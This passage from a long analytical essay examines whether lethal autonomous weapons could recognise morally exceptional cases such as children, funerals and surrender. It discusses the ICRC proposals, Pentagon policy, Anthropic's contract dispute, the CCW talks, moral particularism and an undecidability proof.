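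The ban would prevent the ethical governor's failure at the funeral in the open field, because the drone could not attack the men without a human decision. The ban would not have changed what happened in 2006 or 2009, because people made those decisions. The CIA's planners knew about the funeral in Makeen, had time to think, and attacked anyway.

People near a permitted target would remain at risk. The men in the 2006 photograph were standing near a vehicle, and a weapon designed to destroy vehicles could have killed them without targeting them. The ICRC would therefore also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would protect mourners beside an ordinary pickup truck but not beside an armoured carrier.

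The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes software that only advises people. An operator using such software to approve 80 targets an hour would comply with the ban but have little chance of noticing that a target was at a funeral.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which grew out of work by the group that Scharre led, sets American policy. The 2023 version requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the directive's definition, under which a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can override it.

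The phrase about judgement doesn't specify who must judge, or when. An operator who examines every target exercises judgement, and so does a commander who studies a valley for a week before releasing a machine into it. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a patrol in a village can often wait.

The directive gives no definite answer in the case of the child with the rifle. One commander, knowing that the enemy uses children, might insist that a person look at each target. Another might decide that choosing the area and the type of target was enough, and both could say they had followed the directive. The same problem arises with the funeral, because nobody would have to look at the men inside the kill zone if drawing it counted as the appropriate judgement.

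The Pentagon could make the phrase more useful by defining what is appropriate in particular settings. Where armed people may be children, mourners or men trying to surrender, it could require someone with a live picture to approve each attack, and give that person a minimum time to decide. For most fighting on land, this would come close to the ICRC's proposed ban.

### Anthropic's limit on its models

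A supplier can impose its own limits. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that talks about new terms collapsed in late February 2026. The Pentagon wanted terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight or for mass surveillance of Americans.

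Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the company's limit on weapons by saying that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). A source close to the company said that the systems behave unpredictably in novel scenarios, which in a weapon could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation. This worry applies directly to exception cases, since many would be novel to a model. But it concerns what machines can do now. Her Campus' *Automized Killings* says that Anthropic offered to help make such systems more reliable, so the company may not object to them in principle.

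Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company setting the terms. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Amodei replied that operational decisions belong to the military, and that his company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use. A veto-only machine, by contrast, would check each attack.

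Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued. Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* quotes the government's argument that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". The government feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation if the company thought its limits were being crossed. Commanders do need software that will keep working, but if these models are so easy to manipulate, an enemy might manipulate them too, which is a reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons.

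Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful because it was arbitrary and retaliated against protected speech (Isenberg, 2026, *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*). Her grounds had little to do with whether Claude could choose targets well. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic had filed a second lawsuit, upheld the label with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

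Anthropic's limit would keep Claude out of a machine that decided by itself to fire on the child or the funeral, but the Pentagon could use another company's model. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the designation, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon shared OpenAI's principles on human oversight of weapons. The limit also allows Claude to advise the people who decide. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Wall Street Journal that American forces had used Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran. Anthropic can insist that a person make the final decision, but it cannot easily check how much time that person spends on it.

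### Settings where exceptions are rare

Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only in settings that suit the weapons. The ICRC notes that many are fixed in place and that forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. Typical examples are defences that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or a vehicle. A supervising operator may have only seconds to cancel an attack, but the short time does little harm when the target is a missile.

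Limiting autonomous weapons to areas kept clear of civilians is probably their safest use, and it doesn't require a machine that can recognise exceptions. But exceptions can still arise in those areas. A fence might stop a farmer, while a coerced child would arrive with the attackers, and a fighter could surrender inside the fence. Arkin's simulated drone could attack only in two kill zones, and the funeral took place in one of them. To exclude such cases, a commander has to choose settings with hardly any people, such as the open sea.

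Limits on time and area matter too. Suppose that an exception case arises in a district once every 500 hours on average, and that the cases are independent. The chance of at least one while a machine is active for *t* hours is

1 − exp(−*t*/500).

The chance is about 0.2% for one hour, 5% for a day and 76% for 30 days. If the machine covers ten similar districts for one day, the chance is about 38%. A commander who has just looked at a district can reasonably use a machine there for an hour, but what he saw will soon be out of date.

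Landmines show what happens without the time limit. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and says that armies have used them much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable consequences for people. An officer may choose a minefield's location carefully, but the mines will still be active when civilians return home.

This proposal would in effect keep the machine away from cases like the child with the rifle and the funeral. Soldiers would then have to decide in villages and towns, with all the weaknesses Heller describes. The proposal also depends on commanders keeping to the limits when a machine has worked well at sea and they are short of soldiers on land.

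### Directives written in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests that commanders could make decisions for a machine before it goes out of contact. She bases the idea on the advance care directive, a document in which a patient states which treatments to withhold if they can no longer decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" listing what the machine may and may not do, and would remain responsible for the result.

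He would prepare by rehearsing with the machine in simulation. Engineers would slow down fast operations, such as defending against a cyberattack, so he could work through each decision. They would speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so he did not lose concentration. Experts would explain the likely outcomes. Devitt stresses that the directive must also cover inaction. In her example, an unmanned vessel comes near a stranded boat full of people and could help them, but doing so might give away its position.

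She warns that the medical version often disappoints. Patients' conditions change quickly, doctors and patients seldom talk in enough depth to cover what may happen, and there is a lot of evidence that the directives fail to improve important outcomes. But she argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to functions that somebody can plan for.

Another weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a machine out of contact has nobody to notice when its commander's instructions don't fit what has happened, as a relative or doctor at the bedside may when reading a patient's directive. Devitt accepts that the machine could not change its mind or depart from the actions its commander authorised.

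Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who decide early have more time to think but know less about the situation than people who decide on the spot, who may have no time to think. They recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and letting people make last-minute changes. But they also list the main reasons armies want autonomy: the radio link may fail, events may move too fast, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. Last-minute changes are difficult or impossible in all of these situations, so the directive may have to work without them.

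An advance directive could handle the case of the child with the rifle fairly well. Probably no one will be able to tell whether the rifle is loaded, so a commander loses little by deciding early. He can find out beforehand whether the enemy uses children, take advice on how much risk to accept for their sake, and order a machine operating on its own never to fire on anyone who may be a child. The extra time is most useful for the moral question of how much risk to accept, for which McMahan knew no formula.

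A commander can also foresee some funerals, as the CIA did before the strike in Makeen. After killing fighters in a place where burials follow within hours, he could forbid attacks on nearby gatherings for 24 hours. This rule would probably have protected the men in 2006 even if they had been in an open field, and the machine would not have had to recognise a funeral. But the rule would also protect a meeting to plan revenge, and would miss the burial of a man who died of his wounds a week later.

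The quality of a directive depends on the effort behind it. Devitt thinks a commander who received misleading or partial information has not really made the decision. She also worries about people making choices through a "box ticking ritual", which is a risk with the tick-boxes in Arkin's prototype.

### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons.

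The 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's chair moved this phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to these weapons. The July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC, requires human judgement and control and lists measures for putting them into practice. It also bans weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and calls for tests in realistic and varied conditions. But it does not ban targeting people, and it no longer limits targets to objects that are military by nature.

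The wording about judgement is therefore closer to American policy than to the ICRC's proposal, and states already interpret it differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey said at the experts' final session that the references to judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised earlier. If those functions include choosing targets, a commander could satisfy the text by drawing a kill zone, and no human would have to check whether the armed people inside it were, for example, attending a funeral.

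The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may be a binding protocol. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

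InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what all the others support.

Supporters want rules before armies use autonomous weapons routinely. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cites growing reports that armies are already testing and deploying them. It warns of unlawful killings and weaker accountability for them. Opponents answer that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and is sufficient. Turkey accepted the experts' text as a technical reference but did not want it used as the basis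 for a binding treaty.

The opponents' argument is reasonable for a fighter who surrenders, because the law already protects him and a treaty would mainly help to enforce it. The argument is much weaker for insurgents at a funeral, because existing law probably allows an army to attack them. A treaty that only restated the law would not help them, but the ICRC's ban would at least prevent a machine from deciding whether to attack them.

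Stop Killer Robots named the UN General Assembly as another possible forum if the talks in Geneva failed to reach consensus, according to Anews. States could agree on a stronger treaty there without Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join.

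## Whether rules can cover these cases in advance

Advance directives, treaties and programs all require someone to say beforehand whom to spare. The table compares the main cases. Its last two columns matter because even a good rule is of little use if nobody can observe the fact it depends on, or if obeying it leads to too many deaths.

| Case | What makes killing wrong | Can a rule state it? | Can anyone observe it in time? | Cost of holding fire |
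|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child forced to carry an empty rifle | He is no threat | Yes | Rarely, because the chamber is hidden | None if the rifle is empty, perhaps a life if it is loaded |
| Girl scouting for the Taliban | She is too young to be responsible, and the soldiers have other ways to protect themselves | Yes, if someone estimates the risks | Partly; the soldiers took her radio for a whistle | A firefight |
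| Insurgents at a funeral | Families must be able to bury their dead safely | Roughly, after repeated repairs | Often, after watching for some time | The fighters escape and may kill later |
| Soldier caught bathing | Disputed | Only crudely | Yes | About a tenth of a death, on the earlier estimate |
| Fighter who surrenders | He has left the fight | Yes, and Article 41 does | Usually, because he wants people to notice | Little, unless it is a trick |
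| Johnny Hurley, holding a gunman's rifle | He has just stopped the attack | Yes | Only if someone saw the previous minute | More deaths, if he had been the gunman |
| American soldiers doing push-ups | They are on the same side | Yes | Yes, by telephone | An ambush, if they had been insurgents |

In the cases of the child and Hurley, the rule is simply not to shoot someone who is no threat. The officer who killed Hurley did not know that Hurley was no threat, and a soldier facing the child probably wouldn't know that about the child either. A longer list of exceptions would not help a person or a machine without that information.

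The law already contains a rule about surrender, but the men in the dump truck died after a lawyer misread it, and the hostages in Gaza died apparently because soldiers feared a trick. The relevant facts about the bather are clear, but May and Zając would write opposite rules about him. Soldiers disagree too, as Graves and his sergeant did about the same man. Someone has to decide which answer is right before anyone can program it.

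The funeral is the best evidence that a rule can be hard to write even when the facts are known. The child's case mostly shows a problem with detection, which soldiers face as well. Sharkey presented the two cases together, as if they illustrated one difficulty.

According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon could make three kinds of mistake. It could get the facts wrong, make the wrong moral judgement about the right facts, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. Shooting the child would be a mistake of fact, and bombing the funeral in an open field would be a moral mistake. The argument about codifiability concerns only moral mistakes, and Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer of the other two kinds than people do.

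### Why morality might not fit into rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why even carefully written rules leave some cases open. General words have a core of clear cases and a margin where someone has to choose. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this "open texture".

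He gave two reasons: people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully settled what they want in the cases they fail to foresee. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered how much quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment. Article 41 has the same problem. A man who shoots after surrendering has committed a hostile act, but it is less clear how the article applies to one who gets back into his truck and drives off.

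Hart still thought that much of the law works through rules that people can apply without making a fresh judgement each time. Open texture is a reason to have somebody available to decide the marginal cases, and nobody can do that for a machine that is out of radio contact.

Aristotle held that generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell made the stronger claim that nobody could reduce a reasonable adult's moral outlook to a code, because cases would always turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He thought a virtuous person knows what to do by seeing the situation in a certain way, without deducing the answer from universal principles.

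The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) replies that a fluent speaker may simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules. So there could still be a rule behind an answer that someone sees at once.

Each repair to the rule about funerals left or created another mistake, much as McDowell would expect. But McDowell's conclusion requires that every later draft would fail too, and a few failed drafts do not show that.

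Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, offers a possible reason why rules might not cover these cases in advance. Particularists deny that morality depends on general principles, and Dancy argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one context and a reason against it in another. Other facts can also affect whether a reason applies and how strong it is. For example, that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. The offensiveness is then a defeater, a fact that cancels a reason. An enabler is a background condition that a reason needs, such as an audience that will appreciate the joke. An intensifier makes a reason stronger, as a gloomy mood might strengthen the reason to tell a joke.

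In war, the same fact can be a reason for or against an attack. If an enemy cannot defend himself, that is a reason to attack him now, because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers will die. According to May, it is also a reason for a sniper with time to think to hold his fire. If the enemy is defenceless because he is wounded, the law forbids the attack.

Most of the apparent reversals in the exception cases are less radical. Gunfire usually suggests an attack, but at a funeral it may be a salute. The setting changes what the gunfire is evidence of, but the moral question is still whether the man firing threatens anyone. Such reversals make scenes hard to interpret, and a machine would have to learn them, but they do not show that moral reasons are unstable.

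Even real reversals may follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of principles accept this possibility, and that Kant arguably held such a view. On that reading, making someone happy counts in an action's favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy replies that if reasons behave as he says, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". His critics answer that this depends on what goodness and rightness are, since a principle equating goodness with a certain kind of pleasure would be no accident if goodness simply were that pleasure.

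### From particularism to a ban on machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use these views in an argument against autonomous weapons. It is separate from their argument about acting for the right reasons, and runs as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

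For the second step they rely on McDowell and Dancy, and on philosophers who accept principles but think that applying them takes judgement. They leave open whether judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until the two fit together, but they think a programmed machine could have none of these.

Purves and colleagues spend little time on the first step, which is the weaker one. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that engineers can have a machine infer its own principles from sample cases. Purves and colleagues could reply that the trained model is itself a kind of code, since its behaviour follows from stored numbers. But McDowell was arguing against codes that a person could write and apply, so his argument doesn't support the second step if "codifiable" means only that some enormous set of numbers could produce the right answers.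 Purves and colleagues therefore seem to need a broad meaning of "codifiable" in the first step and a narrow one in the second.

Purves and colleagues admit they may be wrong about morality or machines, but say that if they are right, their conclusion holds for every future machine. The blog's author finds the claim about morality fairly plausible but "certainly wouldn't bet" their life on it.

He also imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misses important facts. The machine in his example cannot act on moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. If those figures include every kind of mistake, the people who might be killed have a strong reason to prefer the machine, even if morality cannot be reduced to rules.

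### What "infinite" would have to mean

Sharkey wrote of an infinite number of circumstances, which suggests that their number alone makes a complete list impossible. Suppose a machine describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is armed, is shooting at someone or has surrendered. These features have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations.

A short rule can sort all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no features. For example, "Fire only if the person is shooting at someone and has not surrendered" depends on just two features. It permits firing in a quarter of the combinations (262,144) and forbids it in the rest. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as whether the person is wearing a hat, doubles the number of combinations but doesn't lengthen the rule.

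A short rule can also cover features that interact as much as possible. One example is "fire if an odd number of the 20 features are present". The rule is absurd as ethics, but under it, adding any one feature always changes the verdict, from "hold fire" to "fire" in half of the situations and from "fire" to "hold fire" in the other half. Whether a feature counts for or against firing therefore depends entirely on which others are present, an extreme form of the dependence on context that Dancy describes.

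Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide the verdict for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. The shortest way to state those verdicts would almost certainly be about as long as the full list. A computer could store the list in 128 kilobytes, but someone would have to supply every verdict. A lawyer who decided one combination a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years. With 40 features, the work would take about nine million years.

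The argument from endless exceptions works only if the right verdicts depend at least partly on interactions between the features of a case, and those interactions follow no pattern that anyone can state. Neither Sharkey's passage nor the ICRC's "infinite number of constellations" gives any reason to believe this.

The cases in the table seem to follow a pattern. The same few considerations recur, including whether the person is a threat, how responsible he is, whether there is another way to stop him and who else would suffer. A particularist could fairly object that applying these considerations already requires much of the judgement. A camera can more or less detect that a person is shooting at someone, but it can't detect whether there is another way to stop him. Someone also has to choose the 20 features, and an unforeseen case may depend on a feature that was left out.

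The strongest form of particularism holds that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that if this is true, it is hard to explain what it means for a fact to count in favour of an action. With the list of coin tosses, for example, someone could look up whether to fire in each case, but it would make no sense to say that a man's shooting at people counted in favour of firing, because the verdicts would have no regular connection with it.

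### Whether people could learn a morality without a pattern

A verdict can change several times and still depend on the facts in an orderly way. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. Finally, she learns that many more people died as a result, and decides again that it was wrong.

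Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains an argument against the particularists and defends them against it. According to the argument, people learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. This would be a mystery if wrong actions had nothing in common except being wrong. People must therefore have picked up a pattern, although it may be enormously complex and they may be unable to state it.

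The pattern need not be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no one thing in common and are connected by overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues reply that games may still share a pattern if each has at least one feature from a list. Tsu accepts that this would be a real pattern if the list were short and informative, but not if it merely named every game.

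The argument creates a dilemma for anyone who says soldiers can judge exception cases and machines cannot. If the right answers follow no pattern, it is hard to see how soldiers learned to give them. If there is a pattern, a machine might learn it too, though it could lack the examples or the senses it would need.

Tsu offers several particularist answers. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern has to be short and clear for people to learn it, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for games. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature all birds share. John Horty explains the same ability through defaults, such as the assumption that a bird can fly unless one learns that it is a penguin.

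These answers may defend particularism successfully, but they do little to support Sharkey's position. A program can compare a new case with typical ones, and programmers can write defaults with exceptions. If people learn to use moral words in these ways, without a common pattern, then the lack of a pattern does not prevent a machine from learning them in the same way.

McDowell gives a more serious answer, that people agree in applying a moral word because they share a form of life, including interests, feelings and a sense of what matters. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might notice what several such performances have in common, yet have no idea why they count as piety.

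A machine cannot die or lose a parent, so it may copy people's judgements without understanding the reasons behind them. It would then be most likely to go wrong in unfamiliar cases, where a person could rely on those reasons. The tests in which models applied what they had learned to new policies offer only limited reassurance, because none of those policies involved killing.

However, a shared form of life is partly local. The American drone crew in Uruzgan took the dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban because they knew too little about how other Afghans lived. McDowell's answer therefore also gives a reason to distrust foreign soldiers, though they at least know what it is to mourn someone.

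Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that any apparent lack of a pattern behind evaluative words may have general causes that are not specific to evaluation. If he is right, the lack of an obvious pattern should not make moral words a special problem for machines, which already learn to apply many ordinary words that nobody can define exactly.

Particularists also appeal to history. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes, brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles without reaching wide agreement on any. But philosophers also disagree about particular cases, including the bather, so their failure to agree on principles is better evidence that morality is difficult than that it has no pattern.

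### Learning from examples and its limits

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that learning from examples cannot solve the problem. They distinguish good habits from what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn good habits and reach the moral level of a "nice teenager", but they deny that it could become wise, because wisdom follows neither rules nor generalisations from past cases.

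Their main example is a conflict between principles. Engineers might train a machine on some cases that illustrate respect for individuals and others that illustrate fairness. When the two principles conflict, as they can when doctors allocate scarce treatment, the machine has to decide which matters more. Engineers could use a third set of cases to teach it how to rank them, but it might then need a fourth set to learn when that ranking applies.

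The difficulty is real, but it does not clearly distinguish machines from people, because a person who ranks respect above fairness in one case and below it in another has also learned to do so somehow. Groff and Symons take from Aristotle the idea that the wise person has a power to judge correctly, so their conclusion depends on accepting his account. They acknowledge that Kantians or utilitarians may not be persuaded.

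Groff and Symons also say they would hesitate to let a human with only a teenager's moral judgement make high-risk decisions in combat. But armies give rifles to soldiers of 18 and 19, who have orders to follow and officers to supervise them. A machine could have both too, so the comparison makes a nice teenager's judgement seem more adequate than Groff and Symons intend.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks people could teach a robot by exposing it to moral reflexes they cannot put into words, and that the robot would need only the part of morality its job requires. Nobody in a police force or an army has to master the whole of morality, since police officers don't write laws and privates don't plan campaigns.

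This is a useful correction to Purves and colleagues, since a machine that guards a ship against missiles does not need to know when to break a promise. The correction helps less in a village, where a private on patrol has a narrow job but may still meet a child with a rifle, a funeral and a man trying to surrender in one afternoon.

MacIntosh's standard of "good enough" is also hard to transfer from courts to weapons. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties propose, then searches earlier cases for an argument that supports its choice. If it finds one, he thinks the verdict could be as legally plausible as a human judge's. But a losing party can usually appeal, whereas a man has no appeal if a machine shoots him because it picked one of two plausible interpretations.

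MacIntosh also suggests that the laws of North American countries are a good first approximation to morality. The law of war is a poor approximation in the case of the insurgents at a funeral, and perhaps in that of the bather, because it generally permits soldiers to kill them. MacIntosh accepts that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it. In these two cases, though, a soldier can do better than the law requires without breaking it, by choosing not to kill people it permits him to kill.

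### Defeasible rules and standards

A rule can allow for exceptions without being useless. A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it, like Horty's default about birds. A programmer could give a machine three such rules, each of which overrides the ones before it:

1. Attack identified enemy fighters.
2. Do not attack people at a funeral.
3. Stop anyone who is directing fire at soldiers.

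Under the first rule alone, the machine would kill the mourners, but the second rule protects them. If a mourner uses a radio to direct mortar fire, the third rule applies to him and the second still protects the rest. The programmer can add a fourth rule later without rewriting the others, which is easier than fixing one long rule and resembles how people often explain exceptions.

The machine's weakness is that it treats a rule as valid whenever it has no information that defeats the rule. Richard Holton suggests that sound moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it". On this view, an action is wrong if it is a lie and that's it, meaning no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly say that moral generalisations hold under normal conditions, which may fail in any number of ways. In a bluffing game, for example, the usual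 objection to deception does not apply.

A machine can check for a reason not to attack only if somebody has given it that reason or it has learned it. Push-ups, which made Colonel Sullivan doubt that the men on the hill were insurgents, would probably not have been among the reasons it had.

Another way to leave room for exceptions is to use a standard, such as "use only reasonable force", which gives a criterion and leaves whoever applies it to decide what meets it. A rule, such as "never shoot into a moving car", settles the answer in advance. Rules are easier to follow quickly and to check afterwards, but they go wrong in unusual cases. Standards can handle those cases, but how well depends on the judgement of the people applying them.

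Real law mixes rules and standards. Article 41 firmly prohibits attacking people who are out of the fight, but it applies a standard to decide who is protected, covering anyone an attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight in the circumstances. *Particularism and Principlism in the Law* (2008) argues that attention to particular cases and reliance on principles depend on each other, and are often most valuable when they complement each other.

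A machine with an operator to consult could use the same mixture, applying firm rules to clear cases and referring marginal ones to the operator. Without an operator, someone has to turn the standard into more rules or let a trained model interpret it. Engineers can tell a language model to use "reasonable" force, but what it treats as reasonable will depend mostly on its training.

Dancy thinks that people can rely on one another without principles. A review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one imaginary person who is predictable because he accepts moral principles, and another who is predictable because she reliably judges what matters in each case. An army might come to trust a trained model in the second way, but it would need a long record of the model's decisions in rare and difficult cases, and nobody has one. A commander can at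 least check written rules for mistakes before anyone dies.

### Listing permissions instead

Designers could avoid listing exceptions by using the strategy of police rules, which forbid shooting except in a few listed situations.

Suppose that a permission to fire applies only when ten of the 20 features have particular values. It then covers 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, of the 1,048,576 combinations, fewer than one in a thousand. The machine would hold fire in the other 1,047,552, so designers don't have to write exceptions for them or imagine every person who should be spared. These counts don't measure how often each combination occurs.

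A simple rule might permit the machine to fire only at someone who is shooting at people. It would spare the child with the empty rifle, the Taliban's scout, the bather, the men at the funeral and anyone who had surrendered and stopped shooting. It would also spare mourners who fire into the air, if the machine could tell where they were aiming.

But this permission would have allowed a machine to shoot Johnny Hurley when he fired at the gunman. The designers could exclude people who are defending others, but the machine would then have to work out who had started the violence. The permission would also contain an exception again, with the same problem of open texture in words such as "defending".

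The permission also doesn't cover a child who is correcting mortar fire onto a trapped platoon, because she isn't shooting. If the designers extend it to anyone directing an attack, it may also cover Scharre's girl on the mountain, unless they add the earlier conditions about the danger and other ways to prevent it. With those conditions, the machine would need estimates of the risks.

Holding fire can also lead to losses. Suppose a machine meets 100 armed people, of whom 60 are real threats. With a broad list of permissions, it shoots 54 of the threats and eight harmless people. With a narrow list, it shoots 30 threats and one harmless person. The expected loss is the number of harmless people killed plus *T* times the number of threats missed, where *T* is the loss from leaving a real threat alone. As given earlier, *T* was 0.005 lives for a machine on its own and 2.005 for a machine guarding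 four people.

| Permissions | Threats missed | Harmless people killed | Expected loss, machine alone | Expected loss, machine guarding four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6 | 8 | 8.03 lives | 20.03 lives |
| Narrow | 30 | 1 | 1.15 lives | 61.15 lives |

The narrow list is far better when the machine is alone but far worse for people it is guarding. The example ignores the wrong of killing someone who is only partly responsible, or not responsible at all, for the threat he poses, which would somewhat favour the narrow list. It also ignores later harm by people the lone machine leaves alive, which would favour the broad list.

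Armies have a further reason to dislike narrow permissions. A force that shot only at people who were already shooting would give up ambushes and surprise attacks. Soldiers may accept that limit for a machine guarding a gate but are unlikely to accept it for one sent on an offensive. The limit therefore suits defence much better than attack, and best suits a machine that protects only itself.

### The undecidability result

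Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) try to settle the question mathematically in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They describe a choice between two actions in which one is clearly right and the machine has all the relevant information, and they prove that no program can always choose correctly.

In one military example, terrorists have tampered with the software that drives convoys of vehicles, causing some convoys to crash and kill people. An army sends drones to inspect each convoy's software. A drone must use deadly force if the software is malicious and must not use it if the software is harmless.

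The proof rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work on computation made famous. Suppose that a program H could always predict whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When someone runs D on its own text, D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

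The drone's task is slightly different, because the convoy's software might be guaranteed always to finish quickly. Englert and colleagues show that this guarantee does not help. For any program B, someone could write convoy software that runs B for one step per character of the software's input, then causes a crash if B has stopped by that point. Each run is short, but some input causes a crash if and only if B would eventually stop. A drone that could always recognise malicious software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

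The theorem is sound, but it is about predicting what any program would do with any input. A machine at a funeral has to interpret a few minutes of video, and the proof gives no reason to think this is impossible. None of the exception cases in the table requires anyone to analyse a program.

The proof also rules out only a machine that is always right. Englert and colleagues admit that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial, and that it is hard even to define how well a program would do on "typical" ones. Nobody expects soldiers to judge every case correctly, so a proof that machines must sometimes fail does not show that they would fail more often than soldiers do.

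The proof also does not show that a person would do better, and Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about human abilities. A programmer inspecting the convoy's software by hand might also miss the fault, and the convoy would arrive long before anyone had checked every input.

A drone could avoid killing people in harmless convoys by firing only after it had found an input that causes a crash. It could test inputs one after another, eventually finding one if the software was malicious and otherwise searching forever without firing. This is a permission list with a single entry, and it has the usual drawback that a malicious convoy might kill many people during the search.

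Englert and colleagues worry that a government could misuse their result by calling a machine's war crime an unavoidable exception. That would be a bad excuse for the cases in the table. If a drone bombed a funeral because its rules protected only cemeteries, the fault would lie in a rule its designers could have changed.

The theorem is less useful than their recommendation that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The halting problem does not prevent this, because designers can limit themselves to programs for which they can find such a proof. The proof could show that a machine never fires outside its listed permissions, provided its sensors are accurate. People would still have to decide whether those permissions were the right ones.
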